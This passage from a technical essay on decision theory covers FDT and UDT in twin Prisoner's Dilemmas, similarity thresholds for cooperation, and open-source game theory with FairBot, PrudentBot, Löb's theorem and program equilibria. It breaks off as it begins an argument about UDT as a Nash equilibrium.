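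Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions, and call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They regard the difficulty as technical. People reason sensibly about what would follow if a conjecture were false, without knowing whether it is, and an FDT agent only needs answers to narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would differ. They also consider having the agent ask what would happen if it used some other decision function, but reject this because the agent would still have to imagine that everyone who predicts its actual function predicts the other one instead.

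The technical problem is easy to solve for exact twins. The agent substitutes "defect" for both calls to S and runs the rest of the program, without deriving anything from a false statement. This procedure is definite and never leads to a contradiction, but somebody has to mark in advance which parts of the world count as calls to S. Schwarz suggests replacing the impossible supposition with the ordinary supposition that the agent is the kind who defects. This removes the falsehood, but the agent must still decide whether supposing something about its own kind also changes the twin's kind.

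A further objection concerns what the supposition includes. In Schwarz's example Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT tells him to have children. His father plays the same role as the twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so anyone who uses the first world-program there has the same grounds for using it here. Schwarz remarks that FDT agents lead much worse lives than CDT agents in this case. That is true of people who already exist, but if father and son both followed CDT, the father would have had no son. The example is uncomfortable because the man already has the benefit that his choice is supposed to secure, which is less obvious in the twin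 case.

Comparing the theories by their players' payoffs has a similar problem. FDT twins get 7 and CDT twins get 4, but this comparison changes the opponent along with the player. Suppose the opponent is a machine that runs UDT on the twin problem and plays the result, so that it cooperates with everybody. A CDT player gets 10 against this machine. A UDT player faces a copy, so it cooperates and gets 7. Proponents can reply that a twin is by definition whoever runs one's own algorithm, so the opponent ought to change with the player. Schwarz seems right to conclude that which theory does better depends on how one measures success. Schwarz would also rather build cooperative agents by giving a CDT agent different values. If each twin cares about the other's payoff as much as its own, cooperating raises their combined payoff by 3 whatever the other does.

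### Copies with different labels

Exact sameness of input is easy to lose. Suppose one copy wakes up in a red room and the other in a blue room, and both know this. The world-program now calls S("red") and S("blue"), which are different calls, and nothing in the code forces them to return the same move. An agent that chooses a whole policy has four to compare:

| Policy | Red copy gets | Blue copy gets | Average |
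|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in both rooms | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Defect in both rooms | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cooperate if red, defect if blue | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Defect if red, cooperate if blue | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |

If the agent values both copies equally, or chooses before learning its colour and thinks either colour equally likely, it cooperates in both rooms. If it first learns that it is red and then ranks the policies by what the red copy gets, it prefers the policy in which red defects and blue cooperates. The blue copy likewise prefers the policy in which blue defects and red cooperates. Both therefore defect, and each gets 4. Each wrongly expected the other to cooperate because it assumed they were following the same policy.

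So a colour that affects no payoff can still destroy cooperation. The agent can prevent this by declining to update on its colour, or by noticing that both copies are reasoning about "my colour" and "the other colour", so any trick it devises in those terms will also occur to its partner. Dai's own formalism also prevents it if the copies share an impartial utility function. If that function counts only the red copy's payoff, both copies adopt the last policy in the table and the blue copy sacrifices its own payoff.

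The colours can also be useful if the lone defector's payoff rises from 10 to 20, which leaves the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. The two mixed policies then average 10.5, compared with 7 for mutual cooperation. An agent choosing before it learns its colour would want exactly one copy to defect, and would need the colours to arrange that.

### Copies that cannot tell themselves apart

*Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories*, a post on LessWrong, shows what happens without such a label. In one game, two exact copies each choose heads or tails, and each gets 1 unit of utility if the choices match, so they always win. In another game, each gets 1 unit if the choices differ. The copies do best by choosing at random, which wins half the time. If even their random number generators are identical, they always lose.

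Yet swapping the names "heads" and "tails" for one player turns the first game into the second. In ordinary game theory, renaming a player's options never changes what is rational, but superrational reasoning gives different results for the two games because it depends on which options share a name. The post's author thinks the reasoning is correct in both games and concludes that theories of this kind will not produce as neat a game theory as people had hoped.

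The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same feature, although it is hard to see in the usual description. Suppose each copy has a left and a right button. Pressing left means cooperating for one copy and defecting for the other, and neither knows which copy it is. If both press the same button, one cooperates and the other defects, so each can expect 5.5. If the buttons are labeled, each copy can press the one labeled "cooperate", but the copies may then see different things, so they need a policy. This problem did not arise in the world-program for the twins because it named the outputs "cooperate" and "defect" for both players.

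In the comments, one reader suggests numbering the players, so that player 1 can choose heads and player 2 tails. This is how UDT1.1 solves the two-input game. The author replies that numbered twins in the Prisoner's Dilemma don't have to act alike either. Another reader points out that computer scientists who study networks of identical machines treat agreement and symmetry breaking as separate problems. Two such machines can break symmetry by each tossing n coins and exchanging the results, which fails with a probability of at most 1 in 2^n if the coins are independent. Exact copies learn nothing from exchanging messages, because each receives a message identical to the one it sent.

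### How alike the players have to be

Most potential partners fall somewhere between a copy and a stranger, so we need to know how similar a partner must be to justify cooperating. Two natural measures of similarity give different thresholds.

Let r be the match probability, the probability that the other player does what I do, whichever act I choose. The expected payoffs are:

- cooperate: 7r + 1(1 − r) = 1 + 6r
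- defect: 4r + 10(1 − r) = 10 − 6r

Cooperating is better when 12r exceeds 9, so r has to be above 3/4.

Now let q be the shared-algorithm probability, the probability that the other player runs my algorithm. Otherwise the other player's act is independent of mine, and is "cooperate" with some probability x. This gives:

- cooperate: 7q + (1 − q)(1 + 6x)
- defect: 4q + (1 − q)(4 + 6x)

The terms in x cancel when we subtract, leaving 3q − 3(1 − q), or 6q − 3. So cooperating is better when q is above 1/2, no matter how likely a dissimilar partner is to cooperate.

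The two thresholds agree if an unlike partner matches my move half the time. The match probability is then q + (1 − q)/2, so a q of 1/2 corresponds to an r of 3/4. Both calculations depend on a single quantity, which is how much more likely the other player is to cooperate if I do. Cooperating costs me 3 for certain, and the other player's cooperation is worth 6 to me, so my cooperating has to raise its probability by more than 1/2. The increase is q on one measure and 2r − 1 on the other. (In the game Lewis used, with $1,000 at stake against $1,000,000, the increase only has to exceed 1 in 1,000. That is the same as his threshold of 0.5005 for r.)

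Describing two players as "80% correlated" leaves the measure of correlation unspecified. In the table, a partner unlike the player is assumed to cooperate half the time.

| Meaning of the percentage | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| r = 60% | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| q = 60% | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| r = 80% | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| q = 80% | 6.4 | 4.6 |

At 80%, the agent cooperates on either reading, though the advantage of cooperating is three times as large if the figure means q. At 60%, the agent cooperates on one reading and defects on the other. A statistician might instead take 80% to mean a correlation coefficient of 0.8, which corresponds to an r of 0.9 if cooperation and defection are equally common.

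The figure might also just record how often people have matched. If 90% of people defect and choose independently, two of them will make the same move 82% of the time, but a person who cooperates will match their partner only 10% of the time. So the 82% is not a match probability "whichever act I choose", and q is zero. An agent that mistook the 82% for r would cooperate.

EDT and FDT can disagree even about a genuine value of r, because EDT uses a correlation regardless of its source. Levinstein and Soares give an example in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent also takes both, because the prediction does not depend on its reasoning. By the same standard, FDT should count a partner's similarity only if the partner's decision comes from a computation like the agent's own.

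### Agents that approximate the same theory

Levinstein and Soares write that an FDT agent cooperates with a twin who is running "(a close approximation of) my algorithm," but they concede that nobody has a full theory of similarity between algorithms. Kollin (2022), in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, argues that a close approximation is not enough for the agent to cooperate.

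Real agents can only approximate UDT or FDT, and two agents will almost certainly simplify the calculation in different ways. They then compute different functions, so a graph of the logical dependences needs a separate node for each. Kollin draws arrows from the ideal theory to both approximations and none between them. An agent that uses causal-style logical counterfactuals sets the output of its own node and recalculates whatever is downstream. The other agent's move isn't downstream, so it stays fixed, and defecting gives the agent a payoff 3 higher. Two slightly different FDT agents therefore defect against each other, for the same reason that CDT twins do.

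In FDT's formula, the node an agent sets is specific to its own probabilities, graph and observations. Two agents with slightly different beliefs therefore have different nodes, even if both apply the formula without error, and FDT needs a further rule to connect them.

Kollin prefers a version of UDT that uses logical conditional probability, in which an agent treats its own output as evidence about other mathematical facts, including the other agent's output. Suppose each agent does what the ideal theory recommends 90% of the time, with independent errors, and each initially thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to say "cooperate" or "defect". The two agents then match with probability r = 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. This is above the break-even value of 3/4, so both cooperate, since each expects 5.92 from cooperating and 5.08 from defecting. If they followed the ideal theory only 80% of the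 time, r would be 0.68 and they would defect, because the break-even accuracy is about 85%.

That result depends on the agents not knowing what the ideal theory recommends. Suppose each is already 99% sure that it recommends cooperating, and their accuracy is still 90%. An agent that finds itself cooperating now thinks the other will cooperate with a probability of about 0.90. If it finds itself defecting, it has most likely made an error, and the probability only falls to about 0.83. The difference is far below the required 1/2, so the agent defects. Kollin says that the argument needs the correlation to survive whatever the agents know. That is a demanding condition here, because an agent confident that the correct theory favours cooperation would have little evidential reason to cooperate.

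Conditioning has other drawbacks. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an EDT agent choosing between $1 and $100 that is almost certain it will take the $1. It believes it would take the $100 only if a cosmic ray had disturbed its brain, and it would then need a $1,000 hospital check, so it takes the $1. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a similar problem for agents that learn probabilities for mathematical statements over time. An agent never observes the results of acts it doesn't take, so it may never correct a mistaken belief about them, even when choosing between 5 and 10. Kollin also mentions Troll Bridge, a logical version of the smoking lesion, which people usually take to favour the causal-style version.

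### Replies to Kollin

A defender of FDT could say that two agents have some probability q of using the same approximation. Kollin answers that q would be too small, because there are so many possible approximations and even a slight difference is enough to separate them. This argument is persuasive when q has to exceed 1/2, but much less clearly so in Lewis's game, where a q of 1 in 1,000 is enough.

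Kollin considers several other replies. One is that the agents might approximate the theory in hard cases but follow it exactly in easy ones like the Prisoner's Dilemma. Kollin objects that they would have to draw the line between easy and hard cases in exactly the same place, because on Kollin's account a node stands for a whole table of situations and acts. This definition is demanding. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, a node stands for the output on one particular set of inputs, so what the agents would do on other inputs shouldn't matter. Another reply is that there may be an obvious way to approximate the theory, which both agents will choose. Kollin thinks this would raise the correlation without making the algorithms identical, particularly if one agent has more computing power and would have to give up accuracy to match the other.

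Only one commenter addresses the post's argument, objecting that Kollin takes the rules for logical nodes too seriously. On this view, nodes are practical devices for modelling what happens when one decides, and different agents may reasonably draw them differently. Two similar agents could then share a node, but FDT would not determine whether they cooperate until somebody had chosen how to draw the graph.

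In *notes on can you control the past*, Soares offers a more specific way to connect different agents. One person uses a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1,331 and bets on the answer. Another uses a different calculator to find out whether 1,331 is prime, which includes the same check as a step. That shared step controls the bet, but the longer calculation doesn't. Soares similarly describes a person as a longer calculation that contains a shared algorithm.

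Suppose two agents share a step that recommends a move, and each follows the recommendation with probability f and otherwise acts independently. Changing the recommendation from "defect" to "cooperate" raises each agent's probability of cooperating by f. On average, each agent loses 3f from its own extra cooperation and gains 6f from the other's, so the shared step should recommend cooperation for any f above zero. But an agent that chooses after seeing the recommendation can still gain 3 by defecting. Whether the agent should cooperate therefore depends on whether the shared step or the later choice counts as its decision.

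Kollin discusses a proposal of this kind, in which each agent imagines that it is carrying out the ideal theory and that the other agent's move follows from it. Kollin expects both to defect, because each, predicting that the other will cooperate on these grounds, will take advantage of it. Kollin claims less than the post's title suggests. The post assumes that a reasonable theory should cooperate with a similar opponent, and concludes that anyone who wants this should prefer the conditional version. This is a reason to choose one version of UDT over another, but it gives a causal theorist no reason to cooperate.

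### When two computations may share a variable

To model two agents in a world-program, the programmer must decide whether they are alike enough to write S for both. They clearly are if they run identical code on identical input. The code doesn't have to be identical, because two differently written programs can compute the same function. But the outputs must vary together, not just match. A machine that always cooperates gives the same answer as a cooperating UDT agent, but it would still cooperate if the agent defected. The agent wanted to learn from the world-program whether the outputs vary together.

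In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about which algorithm a physical system is running. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If its users read the sign as we do, the calculator computes the negative of each answer, but if they take it to mean the opposite, the same physical device is doing the same arithmetic as ours.

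We may not need to settle this to make decisions. We can work out what either calculator shows from the other's display, whatever we call the algorithms. Dai's notion of logical dependence similarly covers any known relation between two outputs. Suppose a partner always does the opposite of what S recommends. S gets 1 if it cooperates and 10 if it defects, so it should defect, even though the partner's move depends on S's as completely as a twin's would. MacAskill's example is therefore a stronger objection to the phrase "the same algorithm" than to the idea of dependence. However, it leaves us without a test for dependence, because seeing that two displays agree does not show that they would still agree if one had been different.

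### Links that become true when both players believe in them

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) defines a linking between two agents as a restriction on the pairs of decisions they could reach. "We will both do the same thing" and "we will do opposite things" are both linkings. A linking is self-confirming if two agents who both believe it reach decisions that make it true. Armstrong uses this approach to avoid asking whether the agents are really connected.

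In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who believe that they will act alike compare 7 for mutual cooperation with 4 for mutual defection. Both cooperate, so their belief is true. If they instead believe that they will act in opposite ways, each compares 1 for cooperating with 10 for defecting. Both then defect, which makes the belief false. Armstrong proposes that agents look for self-confirming linkings, such as the first belief, and adopt them as premises when dealing with other agents who would do the same. This proposal doesn't rely on similar code or on a supposition about mathematics.

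The method also works for agents who differ in a known way. Suppose an experimenter tosses a fair coin and creates one copy of an agent on heads or two on tails. Each copy may buy a coupon that pays £1 on tails, and all profits go to one cause. If every copy buys at price x, the expected profit is ½(−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x), or 1 − 3x/2, so they should buy below £2/3. Now give each copy an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon and valuing it at 5 pence more. The copies can still assume that they will act alike if the price is below £2/3 or above £2/3 plus 5 pence, because the difference in taste can't change the decision there. Between those prices they can't, because acting on that assumption could lead a copy that likes the coupon to buy while the other doesn't.

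Mutual defection can also follow from a self-confirming linking. Armstrong points out that CDT rests on one, roughly that the other agent will maximize its utility as if the two decisions were independent. Two players who believe this both defect, as each expected. Armstrong presents his own theory as a practical way to obtain certain gains and does not claim that it is the ideal decision theory. When the agents differ, several bargains may be possible, and the theory cannot determine which to choose without an agreed way of dividing the benefits.

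Adopting a linking alone is also risky. If only one player believes the two will act alike, that player cooperates and gets 1, while the other defects and gets 10. Armstrong's agents avoid this by adopting a linking only with agents who would adopt it too, so they need a way to identify those agents.

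## Programs that cooperate by proof

One way to identify such agents is to read their source code. In an open-source game, each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's code before choosing a move. Some programs can be proved to cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma played this way. The payoffs are still 7 each for mutual cooperation and 4 each for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1.

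### Recognizing an exact copy

The simplest program of this kind cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Howard and McAfee each came up with it in the 1980s. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. Two CliqueBots get 7 each. CliqueBot defects against any other program, so a player who submits one gets at most 4.

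CliqueBot is fragile because it compares text and ignores behaviour. Howard's version was in BASIC and McAfee's was a formula of recursion theory, so the two would have defected against each other. A single extra space would also make two otherwise identical programs defect. A programmer could add a list of approved opponents, but would then have to anticipate what other programmers would write.

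One can often prove what a program will do without running it. Using proofs therefore avoids a problem with the seemingly more natural approach of running the opponent's program and copying its move. If both programs do that, each calls the other forever and neither makes a move.

### Provability and Löb's theorem

FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Kurt Gödel showed how to encode programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can prove statements about programs and about what PA itself can prove. The notation □P means "PA has a proof of P".

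Mathematicians trust PA to be sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, but PA cannot prove □P → P ("if P has a proof, then P") for some statements P. If P is "0 = 1", then □P → P amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem, from 1955, generalizes this result by showing that PA proves □P → P only if it also proves P.

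The proof uses a self-referential sentence L, which PA proves to be equivalent to "□L → P".

1. Suppose PA proves □P → P.
2. Suppose for the moment that L has a proof. Then the equivalent sentence "□L → P" has one too. So does □L, because PA can check any proof of L. Together they give a proof of P, and P then follows by step 1.
3. PA can carry out the reasoning in step 2, so it proves "□L → P". That sentence is equivalent to L, so PA proves L.
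4. Since L has a proof, PA proves □L. Combined with "□L → P", this gives P.

So to prove P, it is enough to show that a proof of P would make P true. Mutual cooperation meets this condition when FairBot plays another FairBot.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Take two FairBots, perhaps written in different programming languages. Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the statement "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

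1. FairBot 1 cooperates if it finds a proof of B, so PA proves □B → A. For the same reason, PA proves □A → B.
2. If "A and B" had a proof, then A and B would each have one. Both searches would succeed, and both programs would cooperate. PA therefore proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
4. Each FairBot finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate.

LaVictoire and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev. The proofs exist, so a long enough search finds them and the programs avoid mutual defection. Mutual defection looks just as stable at first because both programs would defect if neither found a proof. If PA is sound, FairBot also never receives the payoff of 1, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it.

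The argument does not use payoffs, a point Caspar Oesterheld, who studies these games at Carnegie Mellon University, discusses in Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). The same reasoning would apply to any two moves labeled A and B, so a program has to search for a proof of the good one.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies CupodBot, a mirror image of FairBot. CupodBot defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates, so two CupodBots defect against each other. The paper also shows that if FairBot and CupodBot search for proofs up to the same length, FairBot defects against CupodBot and gets 10, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 1. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and each proof into another of equal length,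 so the two programs must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

A real program has to stop searching for a proof at some point. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It implies that two FairBots still cooperate if both search far enough, even if their limits differ. Duclaux and colleagues have since used the proof assistant Lean to check such results for one fully specified proof system. They also point out that showing that no proof of up to k symbols exists may take more than k symbols, and nobody knows how many more. This matters for programs that reason about another program's failed search, but not for two FairBots, which only need their searches to succeed.

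### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 7 when it could have had 10. LaVictoire and colleagues designed PrudentBot to correct this. PrudentBot cooperates only if it finds both of these proofs:

- a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot
- a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects

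PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs PA+1 to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because it finds no proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates. PA+1 can prove that no such proof exists, but PA cannot do so without proving its own consistency. PA+1 also proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, so two PrudentBots pass each other's second test. Their first tests then depend on each other in the same circular way as before, and Löb's theorem gives mutual cooperation. A PrudentBot that used PA for both tests could not cooperate with its copy.

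PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, which fails the second test because it cooperates with DefectBot too. The table gives the payoff to the program on the left.

| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **FairBot** | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| **PrudentBot** | 10 | 4 | 7 | 7 |

LaVictoire and colleagues defend exploiting a program that trusts everyone, which may seem unkind, with the example of a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, but it almost certainly won't, so it technically "cooperates". Nobody thinks the person should cooperate in return by going out and infecting friends.

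Oesterheld has two reservations. First, PrudentBot tests how the opponent treats DefectBot, when it should test whether the opponent would still cooperate if PrudentBot defected. Second, an opponent might submit CooperateBot only some of the time, and otherwise submit a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. A program that exploits CooperateBot would then lose the other program's cooperation.

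LaVictoire and colleagues say their results do not yet imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas. The exchange of source code has to be perfectly reliable, and even the versions with limited searches may need impossibly long computations. People's ability to read one another only slightly resembles reading code. Governments and corporations may be closer to the model, but LaVictoire and colleagues do not think the theorems would be straightforward to apply to them either.

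### A form of UDT that searches for proofs

FairBot has a rule for when to cooperate and never works out which move pays more, so it isn't an instance of UDT. Slepnev also devised a program that does compare payoffs, in the LessWrong post *What a reduction of "could" could look like*. It replaces Dai's undefined mathematical intuition with a search for proofs. For the twin dilemma, world() is the earlier world-program with agent() in place of S(problem), and it returns the player's utility. The agent works like this:

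```
agent():
    search all proofs up to length N for theorems of the form
        "agent() = A implies world() = U"
    return the A that goes with the largest U found
```

We can derive what the agent does:

1. The code of world() gives short proofs that "agent() = cooperate" implies a utility of 7 and that "agent() = defect" implies a utility of 4. Neither proof requires looking inside agent().
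2. The largest utility the agent finds, U, is therefore at least 7. Let A be the move that goes with it.
3. The agent returns A, which makes the premise of that theorem true. If PA is sound, world() then really does equal U.
4. Both players make the same move, so world() can only be 7 or 4. So U is 7, and the agent cooperates.

This is a theorem about an exact version of UDT, and it requires only that PA is sound and that N is large enough to cover the short proof for cooperating. The twin doesn't need identical code, because if a short enough proof shows that it always returns the same move as agent(), the agent can find that proof and use it. To that extent, nobody has to mark in advance which parts of the world depend on the agent's choice.

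However, a causal theorist can accept every step of this argument and still deny that 4 is the right number to compare with 7. Because the agent cooperates, "agent() = defect implies world() = 4" has a false premise, so it would be just as true with any other number in place of 4. A commenter on Slepnev's post makes this point, saying that the argument shows what the agent will do but gives no clear meaning to what would have happened if it had done something else.

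### Spurious proofs

Implications with false premises can also mislead the agent itself. Slepnev's agent avoids this by searching every proof up to length N, but N is arbitrary, and an unlimited search would never end. Suppose instead that the agent can use an idealized device that determines whether PA proves any given statement. For each move, the agent tests the possible utilities in a fixed order and keeps the first one for which a proof exists. Say it tests 1 first for cooperating and 4 first for defecting.

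1. Suppose PA proves that the agent does not cooperate.
2. Then PA also proves "if the agent cooperates, its utility is 1", because a false premise implies anything.
3. The agent tests this statement first, so it records 1 for cooperating. It records 4 for defecting, which is correct.
4. Since 4 is more than 1, the agent defects.

This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so PA proves that if there is a proof that the agent does not cooperate, then the agent does not cooperate. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the agent does not cooperate. The agent defects, and both twins get 4. Löb's theorem therefore leads these UDT agents to defect, although it leads FairBots to cooperate. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) gives the argument for an agent that takes 5 when it could have taken 10.

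The implication in step 2 is spurious. It is true only because the agent never cooperates. An agent could therefore choose badly even if its mathematical intuition never endorses a falsehood. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* points out that this can also happen by accident. If the better option involves a long calculation, the genuine proof of its value is long, but a spurious proof in favour of the worse option can skip the calculation and be short. An agent that tries short proofs first may find the spurious one.

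The usual repair, due to Nesov, is called playing chicken with the universe. Before comparing utilities, the agent checks whether PA proves that the agent will not make some move. If so, the agent makes that move at once. If PA proved that the agent does not cooperate, the agent would therefore cooperate, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, no such proof exists. PA also cannot prove that cooperating implies a utility of 1, because it proves that cooperating implies a utility of 7, and from these two statements it would follow that the agent does not cooperate. The agent finds only the true values of 7 and 4, and cooperates.

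Benson-Tilsen shows that agents of this type are guaranteed to take the best action only if they test the highest possible utility first for every action, which has the same effect as playing chicken. He still finds the repair unsatisfying because the agent deliberately undermines its self-knowledge and might delete the rule if it could edit its code. The rule also doesn't carry over easily to agents that reason with probabilities. In one such framework, an agent that immediately takes any action it assigns probability 0 may only raise that probability to an infinitesimal.

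Even a proof that doesn't start by ruling an action out can give the wrong comparison between actions. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world in which action 2 pays 5, while action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that doing so implies a payoff of 10. If the agent took action 1, PA would have that proof and could also verify that the agent had taken action 1, so it would prove that the payoff was 10 and hence that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, so the payoff would be 0. PA therefore proves that action 1 implies a payoff of 0, and the agent takes action 2. But PA is consistent, so it is natural to think that action 1 would have paid 10.

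### Unequal payoffs and different programs

The derivation for twins also depends on symmetry. Suppose mutual cooperation gives one player 7 and the other 8. The players now maximize different quantities, so they run different programs, agent1 and agent2. Agent1 can prove from the code of the world alone only that if it cooperates, it gets 7 if agent2 cooperates and 1 if agent2 defects. To prove a single payoff for cooperating, it needs a theorem linking agent2's move to its own.

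Agent1 might try to prove that agent2 will find that cooperating yields a higher payoff and therefore cooperate. But agent2 cooperates only if its search does not also find a proof that defecting yields an even higher payoff. To rule out such a proof, agent1 would have to prove that the proof system is consistent, which it cannot do within that system. The agents may then find no useful theorems and use whatever default their programmers chose. The same difficulty arises with equal payoffs if the two programs search to different lengths and neither can prove that their outputs match. Slepnev acknowledges in his post that an agent that tries to reason about a different agent in this way "will fail miserably".

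FairBot does not have this problem. FairBots cooperate whether the payoff for mutual cooperation is 7 or 8, and they cooperate with PrudentBots, which run different code. But they would also cooperate if the payoff for mutual cooperation were 3 each and the payoff for mutual defection were still 4, because their code does not use the payoffs. The proofs so far cover a UDT agent that cooperates with provable copies of itself, and several programs that cooperate more widely but do not maximize utility. They do not show that two different UDT agents will cooperate.

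### Program equilibrium

A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other player's stayed the same. Two FairBots are an equilibrium because FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so no program can get more than 7 against it. A pair of CliqueBots is also an equilibrium, as is a pair of PrudentBots.

The players in this definition are the people who submit the programs, and they can be ordinary causal reasoners. A CDT player who expects to face FairBot should submit FairBot, because the opponent's program will read the submission and respond to it. Choosing a program therefore has a causal effect on the opponent's move, unlike choosing a move in the twin dilemma. Oesterheld notes that the submitted programs follow their code and need not be rational. He does not think anyone has fully settled how the question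 of which program to submit relates to that of what a program should do when others are predicting it.

Two DefectBots are in equilibrium too, since no program can get more than 4 against DefectBot. Many unequal outcomes are also possible. In one of Oesterheld's examples, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first player gets 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 1 = 4.6 and the second gets 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 10 = 8.2. Each program can enforce this arrangement by defecting against any opponent that doesn't follow it. The first player is treated badly but would get only 4 by refusing. In general, programs can sustain any outcome that gives both players at least the 4 they could secure by defecting. Oesterheld has mixed feelings about this result, which game theorists often present as good news, because it allows many bad outcomes and makes it harder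 for the players to settle on the same one.

Duclaux and colleagues studied which equilibria a population might reach. They used eight programs, with payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and, if only one player defects, 3 for the defector and −1 for the other player. The equilibria fell into three groups, with both players getting 2, 1.5 or 0. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submitted FairBot at least one time in nine. They then simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common, and every starting mixture they tried ended in full cooperation. When they added two more programs, 97.5% of the starting mixtures did.

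### Simulating the opponent

Oesterheld found a way for a program to copy its opponent's move without using proofs or running forever. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without running the opponent's program. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program with its own code as input and copies the resulting move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation calls another until one stops and cooperates. Every earlier call copies that move, so both programs always cooperate. The chain has about 1/ε calls on average.

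Cheating does not pay if ε is below 1/2. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability p. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and the opponent's expected payoff is

4 − 3p + 6[ε + (1 − ε)p] = 4 + 6ε + (3 − 6ε)p.

This rises with p whenever ε is less than 1/2. If ε is 0.01, always cooperating earns the opponent 7 and always defecting earns 4.06.

Oesterheld's program only needs to run its opponent, which may be possible even when proving anything about the opponent is not. It can also cooperate with an opponent that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will too". That proof is easy to find because Oesterheld's program copies its opponent except when, with probability ε, it cooperates unconditionally. But the program is slow when ε is small, and like FairBot, it cooperates with CooperateBot.

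It also allows little more than one simulation per call. With three players, a program might simulate both of the others, but each simulation would start two more, and the number of simulations would grow faster than the stopping rule could cut it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer solved this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, so that every simulation stops at the same depth. Programs that share random numbers can sustain the same range of equilibria as programs that compare source code. Without shared numbers, two players who simulate a third may disagree about whether she defects, and then they cannot punish her together.

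### Language models as readers of code

Recent work replaces proofs and exact simulations with a language model's reading of the opponent's strategy. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests language models in games where each side can see the other's program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a model reads the opponent's code, writes a program in response, and revises it using the game's payoffs and tests for software errors. The method worked in several coordination games and a cooperative food-gathering task. Players in such games mostly want the same thing, so this success is little evidence of how the method handles the temptation to defect.

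*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) uses nine strategies, each a short document in ordinary English rather than code. One player, the dictator, either shares 60 units equally or takes them all. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 determines which by applying the dictator's strategy to the recipient's. Every strategy plays both roles against every other. With Glass's logarithmic utilities, two strategies that share get about 6.9 each, and two that take get 4.1 each. If only one takes, it gets 7.5 and the other gets 3.4. Each pairing is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma.

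The highest-scoring strategy, Mirror, shares if and only if the recipient would share with it. Always sharing came second to last, and always taking came last. The payoffs favour conditional sharing because a player gains about as much from being shared with once as it loses by sharing five times.

Mirror resembles FairBot, but its rule, "share if and only if they would share with me", doesn't alone determine what two copies of it will do. The rule is satisfied if both copies share and also if both take. Löb's theorem determines the outcome for two copies of FairBot because FairBot's rule is about what it can prove. For Mirror, the outcome depended on the language model's judgement, which was that the copies would share.

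## Mixed populations and players with different aims

UDT agents can cooperate with copies of themselves, and FairBots can cooperate with any program whose cooperation they can prove. But most players cannot read one another's code, and they may follow different decision theories or want different things, so the best policy depends on who else is playing.

### When everyone wants the same thing

The easiest games are those in which all the players have the same utility function. In *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, Slepnev observes that everyone following UDT is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing strategy alone. It also gives everyone the highest expected utility the game allows. The argument is short:

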